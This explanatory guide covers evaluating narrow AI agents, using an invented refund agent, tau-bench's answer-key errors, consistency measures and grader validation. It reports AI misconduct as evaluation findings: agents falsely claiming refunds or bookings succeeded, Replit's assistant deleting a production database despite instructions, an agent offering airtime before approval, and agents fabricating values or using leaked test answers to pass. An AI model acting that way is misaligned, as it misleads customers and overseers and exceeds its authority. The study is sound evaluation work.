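# Evaluating AI agents on narrow tasks: recovery, escalation, progress and staged deployment

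## What an agent evaluation contains, and what a success rate leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a database search or a payment function, reads the result and picks its next call, repeating this until it finishes or stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort support tickets, repair code and move data between systems. Testers evaluate an agent by giving it prepared cases, usually with copies of the real tools, and checking what it did.

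NIST, the US standards agency, uses much the same definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The request covers only systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system. Those changes make an agent harder to test than a model that answers one question. A tester can grade an answer by reading it, but an agent takes many steps, each building on the last. A wrong order number in the second step can spoil the ten that follow, and by the end the agent may have moved money or deleted a file.

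*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) follows Morris and colleagues in defining a narrow system as one designed for a clearly scoped task or a limited set of such tasks. The paper rates generality from 0 to 5, and a system that handles one family of closely related tasks rates a 2. "Narrow" describes the job, so the model inside may be, and usually is, a general one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 70% of the deployed agents they surveyed ran on off-the-shelf models steered by written instructions.

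An agent with a narrow task can still do harm. *Characterizing AI Agents* rates a Waymo self-driving car 2 for generality but 4 out of 5 for its power to change its surroundings. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades is as narrow as one that executes them, but only the second can lose a client's money by itself.

### The parts of an evaluation

A hypothetical refund agent for an online shop has five tools, which let it look up an order, look up the refund policy, issue a refund, message the customer, and hand the case to a member of staff.

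Most of the vocabulary for testing such an agent appears in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A *task* is one test case, with a fixed starting state, an instruction, permitted tools and stated conditions for success. In one of the refund agent's tasks, a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The order record shows that the kettle cost $80 and was delivered nine days ago, and the policy allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days. The agent passes if it refunds $80 to that order exactly once and sends her a truthful message.

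One attempt at a task is a *trial*. The same model can act differently on the same input, so testers run several trials of each task. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, with every message, tool call and tool result. The *end state* is the condition of the shop's database when the trial is over. A *grader*, which may be code, another language model or a person, scores some aspect of the trial. One task often needs several graders. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund case, code checks that the refund exists, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount was no more than $100. A language model scores whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

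The transcript may not match the end state. A flight-booking agent may close with "Your flight has been booked" when the database has no reservation, and a grader that reads only the conversation will pass it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed trials from tau2-bench, a public set of customer-service tests, by what the agent's last message claimed. In airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a claim of success that the records contradicted. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Advani does not attribute the whole difference to this checking, because telecom was the only domain that allowed it and also differs from the others in other ways.

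An agent evaluation uses two pieces of software that are both called a harness. The agent harness runs the agent by passing the model's tool calls to the tools and returning the results. The evaluation harness sets up the starting state, launches the trials, records them, applies the graders and adds up the scores. A score therefore measures the model and the agent harness together, and a fault in either harness can distort it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed faulty grading and unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive agent harness.

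The refund agent's test set, also invented, has 40 tasks. In 20 a refund is due, in 10 the agent should refuse, and in 10 it should hand the case to a person. Forty is a normal size to start with, since Anthropic's guide recommends 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. The guide also recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. An agent that paid every request would score 100% on a set made only of due refunds, but 50% on this set. An agent that handed every case to staff would score 25%.

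### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the shop tests two agents on the 40 tasks, with five trials per task, or 200 trials per agent. Each agent succeeds in 160 trials, a success rate of 80%.

Agent A fails on the same eight tasks every time. In each, the customer is owed a refund and paid partly with a gift card. The order lookup returns two payment lines, and the agent hands the case to staff. This counts as a failure because the agent could have issued the refund itself, but the customer still gets her money a day later.

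Agent B fails one trial out of five in every task. In the failed trials, it does one of three things. If a refund is due, it says the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool. If it should refuse, it pays. If it should hand the case over, it pays without asking anyone.

| Invented results, every order worth $80 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
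| Tasks passed in all five trials | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Improper refunds | none | 20, worth $1,600 |
| False messages that a refund is on its way | none | 20 |
| Failures that reached a member of staff | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The shop can work around Agent A's failures by sending gift-card orders straight to staff, which doesn't lower accuracy, and a programmer knows where to look for the cause. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base much of their case against a lone accuracy figure on this point. Failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks permit debugging and guardrails, unlike failures that change from run to run. But when the same kinds of task fail every time, the score depends heavily on the mix of cases. Agent A gets 98% right if gift-card refunds make up one live request in fifty, but 67% if they make up one in three after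 Christmas, while Agent B stays near 80% whatever the mix.

Current agents show much of Agent B's pattern. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday in an office job, with language models playing their colleagues, and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Among tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time, so it solved about a third of them on some runs and failed them on others.

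A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That counts as one failed task, the same as a report with the wrong date format. In the researchers' own tests of 15 models, severe violations were rare. The most common violation in customer-service tasks was an incorrect charge or refund, which is the kind of error a refund agent has the most opportunities to make.

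How long the damage lasts depends on whether the agent detects that something went wrong. Staff see Agent A's unfinished cases the same day, but Agent B's customer waits for money that nobody has sent, and the shop's system shows the case as closed. Across the eight model families that Advani compared, false claims of success made up between 13% and 79% of failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the work of Rabanser's group, stated in March that most agents cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail. The group's later results, with models released up to the middle of 2026, are somewhat better. The agents' ratings of their own confidence generally separated successes from failures more sharply than before on customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling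 tasks.

An agent may need to ask for help even when it has made no mistake, because it may do the work correctly and still lack the authority to do it. In one office task from Barres and colleagues, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule has changed at short notice. In two out of three runs, the best agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it passed the task's other 11 checks. Across all models in the study, agents passed 92.8% of checks on technical work and 61.3% of checks on discretion and fairness.

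Real agents rarely differ as much as A and B, and an agent can have some of the four properties without the others. For example, an agent could fail on the same eight tasks every time and pay out money wrongly in each.

Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found steep gains in accuracy but only small gains in their combined measure of reliability. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent and have no failures to detect, but say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Similarly, in the office study, a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with how models did on most checks (0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is suggestive at best, because it rests on only 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the automatic grader agreed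 least.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

How much these differences matter depends on whether someone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be what Rabanser and colleagues call "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestions and rejects the bad ones, but an unattended customer-service agent's output takes effect without review.

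Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a week and uses Agent B for refunds, which gets 200 of them wrong. If the agent acts alone, all 200 errors reach a customer or the shop's bank account. If staff approve every action first and catch nine errors in ten, 20 get through. The agent's failure rate is 20% in both arrangements. Staff must do 1,000 reviews a week, however, so the shop saves only the difference between the time it takes to handle a request and the time it takes to check one. Staff also have to check the refund record, because a false message that a refund is on its way reads just like a true one.

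Most agents in use have had a person to step in or check their work. Pan and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even agents serving outside customers typically supported human experts, who made the final check. The data are a year old, and people may supervise agents less closely now.

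The evidence suggests that a second language model can't reliably replace staff reviewers when it has no list of what to look for. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, and four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. The models judged the two runs with the unapproved airtime offer favourably in all 30 readings. A model grader with a written set of checks did far better, matching the agreed verdict of human reviewers on 97.8% of rulings. But Advani found that even with the full task specification, model judges did little better than chance at telling false claims of success from real successes, apparently because confident closing messages misled them.

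Many companies will want an arrangement in between, where the agent finishes most cases alone and a person checks the rest. The success rate is a particularly weak guide to how much checking this requires. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and a fixed policy then determined which verdicts a clinician had to review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for the same reliability target of 76%, the system built on GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and the one built on Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits between two agents whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. The result covers one kind of work and one kind of review policy, so the two models could well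 rank differently for refunds.

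## Specifying a narrow task and checking its result

A success rate is only as accurate as the grader's verdicts, which are wrong more often than one might expect. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used public test sets for agents and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in one set, tau-bench, which was higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o.

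Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the tester wants to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. The do-nothing agent passed tasks without any knowledge of airline tickets, so those tasks lacked task validity.

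### What a narrow job makes easier

Both conditions are easier to meet when the job is narrow. A refund request has one or two correct outcomes, and a tester can list most of the possible errors and check for each one: the wrong amount, the wrong order, a second payment, a payment the policy forbids, or a refund that is promised but not paid.

It is also easy to measure how well people do a narrow job. The shop's staff could work through the 40 refund cases in a day or so, with the same tools and the same policy. If they got 38 right, the shop could compare their 95% with the agents' 80%, and it would want to check whether the two misses were due to faulty tasks. Such a baseline is harder to get for open-ended work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in the sciences, assesses itself against the Zhu group's checklist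 and names the missing human baseline as its main gap.

The drawback of a narrow test is that its result applies to little except the job tested. A shop that tests its agent only on refunds won't know how it handles warranty claims, and even a similar job can be much harder. In March 2026 Sierra, which created tau-bench, released *𝜏³-Bench* with a new set of banking tasks, where the agent has to find the rules in 698 internal documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of them, and on 40% when it was given the exact documents it needed. In the same release, Sierra reported that text agents with reasoning scored about 85% on the customer-service tasks it used to compare text with voice. Newer models will have changed both numbers.

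### Writing one task

Anthropic suggests looking for real cases in the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that affect users most. A full write-up of the cracked kettle case might look like this.

| Part of the task (invented) | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Today is 10 June. Order 5512 is one kettle, $80, paid by credit card, delivered on 1 June. No refund exists. |
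| Customer's instructions | Your kettle arrived with a crack in its base. You want your money back on your card, and you don't want a replacement. Give the order number if asked. Agree if the agent offers $80. |
| Policy | Damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment method. State the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying. |
| Tools | Look up an order, look up the policy, issue a refund, message the customer, hand the case to staff |
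| Required end state | Exactly one refund of $80 on order 5512, to the original card. No other record changes. |
| Required conduct | The customer agrees before the payment. The last message gives the correct amount and contains nothing untrue. |
| Reference solution | Look up the order, look up the policy, offer $80, wait for agreement, issue the refund, confirm it |

The starting state includes a date because the right answer depends on it. If the test used the real date, the order would be more than 30 days old by July and the agent should refuse. Some of tau-bench's airline tasks had a similar fault. According to Princeton's results page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, they referred to past dates, which made the requested actions impossible.

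Every trial also needs a fresh copy of the starting state. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history that earlier trials had left.

The agent must be able to see every rule the graders enforce. Anthropic describes a fault in tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. Agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

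The test tools should accept and reject the same requests as the live ones. Suppose the shop's test refund tool blocks any payment above the price of the order, but the live tool doesn't. The agent could then repeatedly try to overpay in tests without anyone finding out what it would do with real money.

Specifying the end state takes the most thought. If the policy allowed store credit and the customer would be equally happy with it, there would be two correct outcomes. The tester can rule one out in the customer's instructions or accept both. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the answer key include every state a successful agent could reach. They also recommend checking records that should stay the same, which is why the kettle task has the line about other records. Without that line, an agent could pass after refunding the kettle even if it also cancelled the customer's next order.

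A reference solution is a run that the tester knows to be correct. If it passes all the graders, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one right answer. This doesn't show that the graders reject wrong answers, so the shop should also script four runs that should fail: one that does nothing, one that promises the money without sending it, one that pays twice, and one that pays before the customer agrees. It should then script a few correct runs that differ from the reference, for example by looking up the policy first or by writing "eighty dollars" in words, and check that they pass. One of the grading faults that Anthropic fixed on CORE-Bench was that the grader expected 96.124991 and marked 96.12 wrong.

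Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working independently, would agree on whether an agent passed. If one staff member counts a hairline crack as damage and another doesn't, the agent's result will depend partly on whose view went into the answer key. Anthropic adds that when a current model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken.

### Choosing the set

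When Anthropic built web search for its Claude app, it learned to test both when the model should search and when it shouldn't. The tests included questions that needed a search, such as one about the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic revised both the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right.

Refusal tasks catch an agent that always pays, but an agent that does nothing can pass them. The do-nothing agent got its 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks because in that share of them the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The database should be the same before and after such a task, so an agent that never replies leaves it in the correct state. On the shop's 40 tasks, a silent agent would pass all ten refusal cases, or 25% of the total, if the graders looked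 only at the refund records. To pass, the agent should also have to look up the order and tell the customer the actual reason for the refusal.

Forty tasks can be enough at the start because, as Anthropic points out, early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. With one trial per task, a score of 80% on 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A fix that takes the agent from 50% to 80% will stand out. A later improvement from 80% to 85% is a difference of only two tasks out of 40. To detect it reliably, the shop would need about 900 tasks per version if each version ran on different tasks, and fewer if both ran on the same ones.

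That margin is valid only if the 40 tasks are a random sample of requests, and tasks drawn from past failures are not. They are probably harder than the average request. The set is good for comparing two versions of an agent, but it gives a poor estimate of how many live customers will get the right result.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code is the best grader for anything with an exact answer. It is fast, cheap and gives the same result every time. For the kettle, it can check whether there is one refund, for $80, on the right order. But it rejects correct answers in forms that nobody anticipated. A language model can handle free wording, so it can judge whether a message explained the refusal clearly, but it costs more and its judgments vary. People who know the job give the most trustworthy judgments, but they are too slow and expensive to read every trial. Anthropic advises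 using code wherever possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to check the models.

Some checks can be split between code and a model. To catch false promises, the shop could have a model decide whether the last message tells the customer that a refund has gone through, and have code check whether the refund exists. The model then doesn't have to decide whether a confident message is true, which the judges in Advani's study did badly.

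Before relying on a model grader, the shop has to compare its verdicts with people's, and overall agreement is a poor measure. Suppose that two members of staff read the 200 transcripts from Agent B, which sent 20 false messages saying that a refund was on its way. They work separately, without seeing the model's verdicts, and then settle their disagreements. The model grader passes 178 of the 180 honest transcripts and 10 of the 20 false ones. It agrees with the staff on 94% of the transcripts despite missing half of the false messages, and a grader that passed everything would still agree on 90%.

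So the shop should report two error rates, the share of good trials that the grader fails and the share of bad trials that it passes. The second rate is based on only 20 transcripts here, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Staff would need to seek out more bad transcripts, since a random sample contains few. They should also grade transcripts independently and measure how often they agree, because a model is unlikely to apply a standard consistently if two colleagues can't. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking whether the model gives the same verdict when it grades the same transcript twice.

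Anthropic's advice on the model's instructions is to grade each quality separately and let the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. If the shop adjusts the instructions until the model agrees with staff on one batch of transcripts, it should measure the error rates on another batch.

### How tau-bench works

Much of what testers know about these problems comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is built around two invented businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, originally a version of GPT-4, plays the customer. Its instructions are hidden from the agent, and it receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

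In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

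The score multiplies two conditions, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. The conversation can take any course, since only the database and the required facts count. This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To write such tasks, the researchers drafted a customer's instructions, ran an agent, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity they found and repeated the process. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero.

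An agent can easily pass the check on messages without giving a correct answer, because the check only tests whether the message contains a given piece of text. Zhu and colleagues point out that in a few tasks an agent could pass by sending the customer the entire database.

### Grading the end state or the transcript

Tau-bench doesn't grade the steps an agent takes, with good reason. Anthropic found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a specific order are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers hadn't thought of. For example, an agent shouldn't fail for looking up the policy before the order.

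Some evidence suggests that extra lookups rarely matter. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared tau-bench trials with successful reference runs, separating actions that change the database, such as issuing a refund, from actions that only read it. Each additional mismatch in the number of changes cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the business, while each additional mismatch in the number of reads cut them by 1% to 19%. This difference is partly due to the scoring, though. Tau-bench fails any trial whose final database differs from the answer key, so an extra change will usually cause a failure, while an extra read can't directly cause one.

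The end state doesn't record everything the shop cares about. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement, and still pass. Later versions have the same problem. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 of the airline cases with the scoring of the successor tau2-bench, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but gives that verdict a weight of zero. Because a successful trial can contain rule violations, they have to be measured separately.

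A sensible rule is to grade the end state by default, and to grade the transcript for any step that the policy requires. In the kettle task, the grader would check the transcript for whether the customer agreed and whether the last message was true, but not for the order of the lookups.

### The errors in tau-bench

For more than a year, AI companies reported tau-bench scores without knowing how many of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked each of the shop and airline tasks. In one airline task, the answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In another, the customer could correctly end up with either no checked bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only the first. They also judged that 31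 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she had two on file and the key accepted only one.

They estimated that these faults capped airline scores at around 70% and shop scores at around 92%. The repeated trials Yao and colleagues describe for the shop tasks may explain part of the difference, though the airline's rules are also more complicated. Cuadron and colleagues then corrected the tasks and ran three models on both the original and corrected airline tasks.

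| Airline success rate | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first when the tasks were corrected. A company using the original scores to choose a model for its airline agent would have rejected GPT-5. The corrections included fuller instructions for the simulated customer, which may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer, but easier tasks alone wouldn't explain why the order changed.

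Rabanser and colleagues treated 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, based on the Amazon audit, and used only the other 26 for their main results. The 13 agents on Princeton's page for the full set, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, scored between 21.3% and 58.8%. The 13 on the page for the clean subset scored higher, between 32.1% and 83.1%. An agent that got all 26 sound tasks right and all 24 faulty ones wrong would score 52% on the full set, so the leading agent there must have passed some of the faulty tasks too. In at least one faulty task, the answer key wrongly specified that the agent should change nothing.

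Removing the faulty tasks also raised the agents' scores for calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, more than for any other aspect of reliability. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Safety scores improved for almost every agent. Consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't account for those weaknesses.

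An earlier paper, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025), found the same kind of change in ranking among agent designs that all used GPT-4o. On all the airline tasks, an agent that reviewed its own work scored 44.8%, ahead of a plain tool-calling agent at 42.4%. Without the tasks that had wrong answer keys, the plain agent led by 55.3% to 51.7%. Removing those tasks may leave an easier set, since annotators probably make the most mistakes on complicated tasks.

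Sierra has since included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in the 2026 release, so a tau-bench score now means little unless the version is reported with it.

One disputed failure had a different cause, a loophole in an airline's policy that Claude Opus 4.5 found while working on a tau2-bench task about booking a flight. The trial failed under the evaluation as written, but Anthropic says the model found a better solution for the customer. The airline may not have wanted that outcome. Suppose that the refund agent's shop never refunds sale items but lets customers exchange them for full-price goods, which do qualify for refunds. An agent that arranges the exchange and then the refund has followed every written rule but defeated the purpose of the rule against refunding sale items. The policy's owner has to decide whether that is a pass, because neither code nor a model grader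 can, and then either close the loophole or add the new outcome to the answer key.

Tasks can also become outdated. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of technical tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May. Nine had broken because outside software they relied on had changed, and eight allowed too little computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for Spark SQL. After the repairs, there were no longer any tasks that every agent failed. The refund set would also become outdated if the shop cut its refund window from 30 days to 14.

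### Reading transcripts to check the test

People find most of these faults by reading what the agent did. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, and it asks whether each failure seems fair.

An automatic grader can reject runs that succeeded. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the runs that an automatic grader had failed on 165 website tasks. They found between 9 and 14 wrongly rejected successes in each of four set-ups of an agent built on GPT-5.5, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Common causes were right answers in the wrong format and changes to the website that the final check missed. The reviewers treated the state of the website as the strongest evidence and the agent's own notes as the weakest, and never let the notes override the state of the website.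 They reread only the failures, so any run that the grader had passed by mistake stayed in the score.

Reading the logs of runs that passed can reveal passes the agent didn't earn. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used automated analysis to find several shortcuts in agents' logs on CORE-Bench, whose tasks require agents to reproduce published results by running the code. One agent couldn't get the script to work and typed made-up values into the file. Another found the answer in an online copy of the test set.

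Transcripts also help show whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or for some other reason. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents made tool calls in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. A refund agent that refuses legitimate requests still fails the shop, but it may need different wording rather than a better model.

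Sometimes a test result is unreliable because of what the agent received before the test began. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew all of one agent's results from its leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

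## Repeated trials and consistency

In the shop's first test, Agent B got four out of five trials right on every task, even though the tasks didn't change between trials. Real agents vary like this because language models generate text partly at random. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates each candidate's probability, and the software picks one at random, favouring the more probable candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output.

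In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

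The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The calculation behind one customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42, and a shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't make this change itself.

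Small differences between runs can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that rounding differences in a reasoning model's first few tokens can lead to a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. An agent also acts on what it writes, so a slightly different search returns different documents, and every later step builds on them. In many tests the simulated customer is also a language model, so the agent may not receive the same messages twice.

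### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated trials. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where one good attempt is enough, such as a bug fix that a programmer can test before using. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that must behave the same way every time, which includes most agents that deal with customers.

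If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A tester doesn't know p, only that c out of n trials succeeded. The usual estimates come from counting all the groups of k trials that the tester could pick from the n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Agent B succeeded in four of five trials. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of them leave out the failed trial, so pass^3 is 40%. Every group of three contains a success, so pass@3 is 100%. The tester calculates these figures for each task and then averages them over the tasks.

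Cubing an agent's observed success rate on a task tends to overestimate pass^3. If the true rate is 75%, cubing the rate observed over five trials gives 50% on average, but the correct value is 42%. Averaging the rates over all tasks before cubing causes a different error, because it assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent.

Two more invented agents show how much that assumption matters. Agent C succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while Agent D always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest.

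| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |
| pass^10 | 6% | 75% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.25 | 1 |

Anthropic's guide states that by ten trials, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. That is roughly right for Agent C, but Agent D stays at 75% on both measures. The gap between the two measures shows how much of an agent's failure rate comes from chance rather than from tasks it can't do.

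The choice of measure can change which model looks best. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three trials per task at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 81.4%. The average score includes partial credit, so the difference doesn't only reflect consistency. Results also depended on the reasoning budget, which limits how much a model can work out before it acts. Raising it from low to high added 23.6 percentage points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on office-style tasks, but at most 3.7 to GPT-5.4's.

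### Outcome consistency

The last row of the table is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, take the success rate p and calculate

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Agent C has a success rate of 0.75 on every task, so it scores (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25 on each. Agent D scores 1 on every task, including those it always fails.

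Agent D is much easier to deploy if the shop can recognise in advance which requests it will fail. Out of 1,000 requests, the shop would send those 250 to staff, and the agent would handle the other 750 without a mistake. With Agent C, whichever 250 requests the shop sent to staff, the remaining 750 would still contain about 188 errors.

The condition is hard to meet, because some feature visible at the start has to distinguish the failing cases from the rest, as the gift-card payment did for Agent A. The shop can't tell from a consistency score whether such a feature exists or what it is. The score shows that a task that failed once will fail again, but a new customer's request is not a rerun of an old task. If Agent D's failures have nothing visible in common, the shop can't catch them in advance any more easily than Agent C's. A shop that thinks it has found the feature should write new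 tasks with and without it, and check that the agent fails the tasks that have it and passes those that don't.

Agent C's failures have a different remedy. If code can check a result before it takes effect, the shop can rerun the agent when the check fails, and 98% of cases would come out right within three attempts. Retrying does not help Agent D, and it is safe only for work that the shop can throw away, such as a proposed repair to a data pipeline. A second attempt at a refund might pay the customer twice.

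### How certain a success rate is

Suppose an agent succeeds in 150 of 200 trials. The standard 95% confidence interval for a success rate p from n independent trials is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 200, this gives 75% plus or minus 6 percentage points. But the trials may not be independent if they are five attempts at each of 40 tasks.

Agent D always gets the same result on all five trials of a task, so its 200 trials contain no more information than 40. With n = 40, the interval is 62% to 88%. For Agent C, the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, so the narrower interval is correct.

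A tester can calculate the margin of error without knowing which kind of agent it has. It can take the standard deviation of the 40 per-task success rates, divide by √40 and multiply by 1.96. The margin is about 6 points for Agent C and about 14 for Agent D.

Most agents fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same task, then T tasks with m trials each are worth about

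T × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, the shop's 200 trials are worth 67. Doubling the number of trials per task would raise that to 73, while doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 133. Repeated trials are necessary for measuring consistency, but after the first few, new tasks do far more to pin down the success rate.

The tasks may not be independent either. Agent A's eight failures all came from gift cards, so they are one weakness counted eight times. The formula is also unreliable for perfect scores. If an agent passes all 40 tasks, it gives a margin of zero, even though an agent that fails 7% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all.

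### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that had survived the Amazon audit, and on the validation set of GAIA. That set has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code and have short answers that a program can check.

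The protocol was to run every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways and compared each agent's accuracy with its normal accuracy:

- GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
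- The test software made tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 20% per call.
- The tools' data changed format but not meaning. For example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

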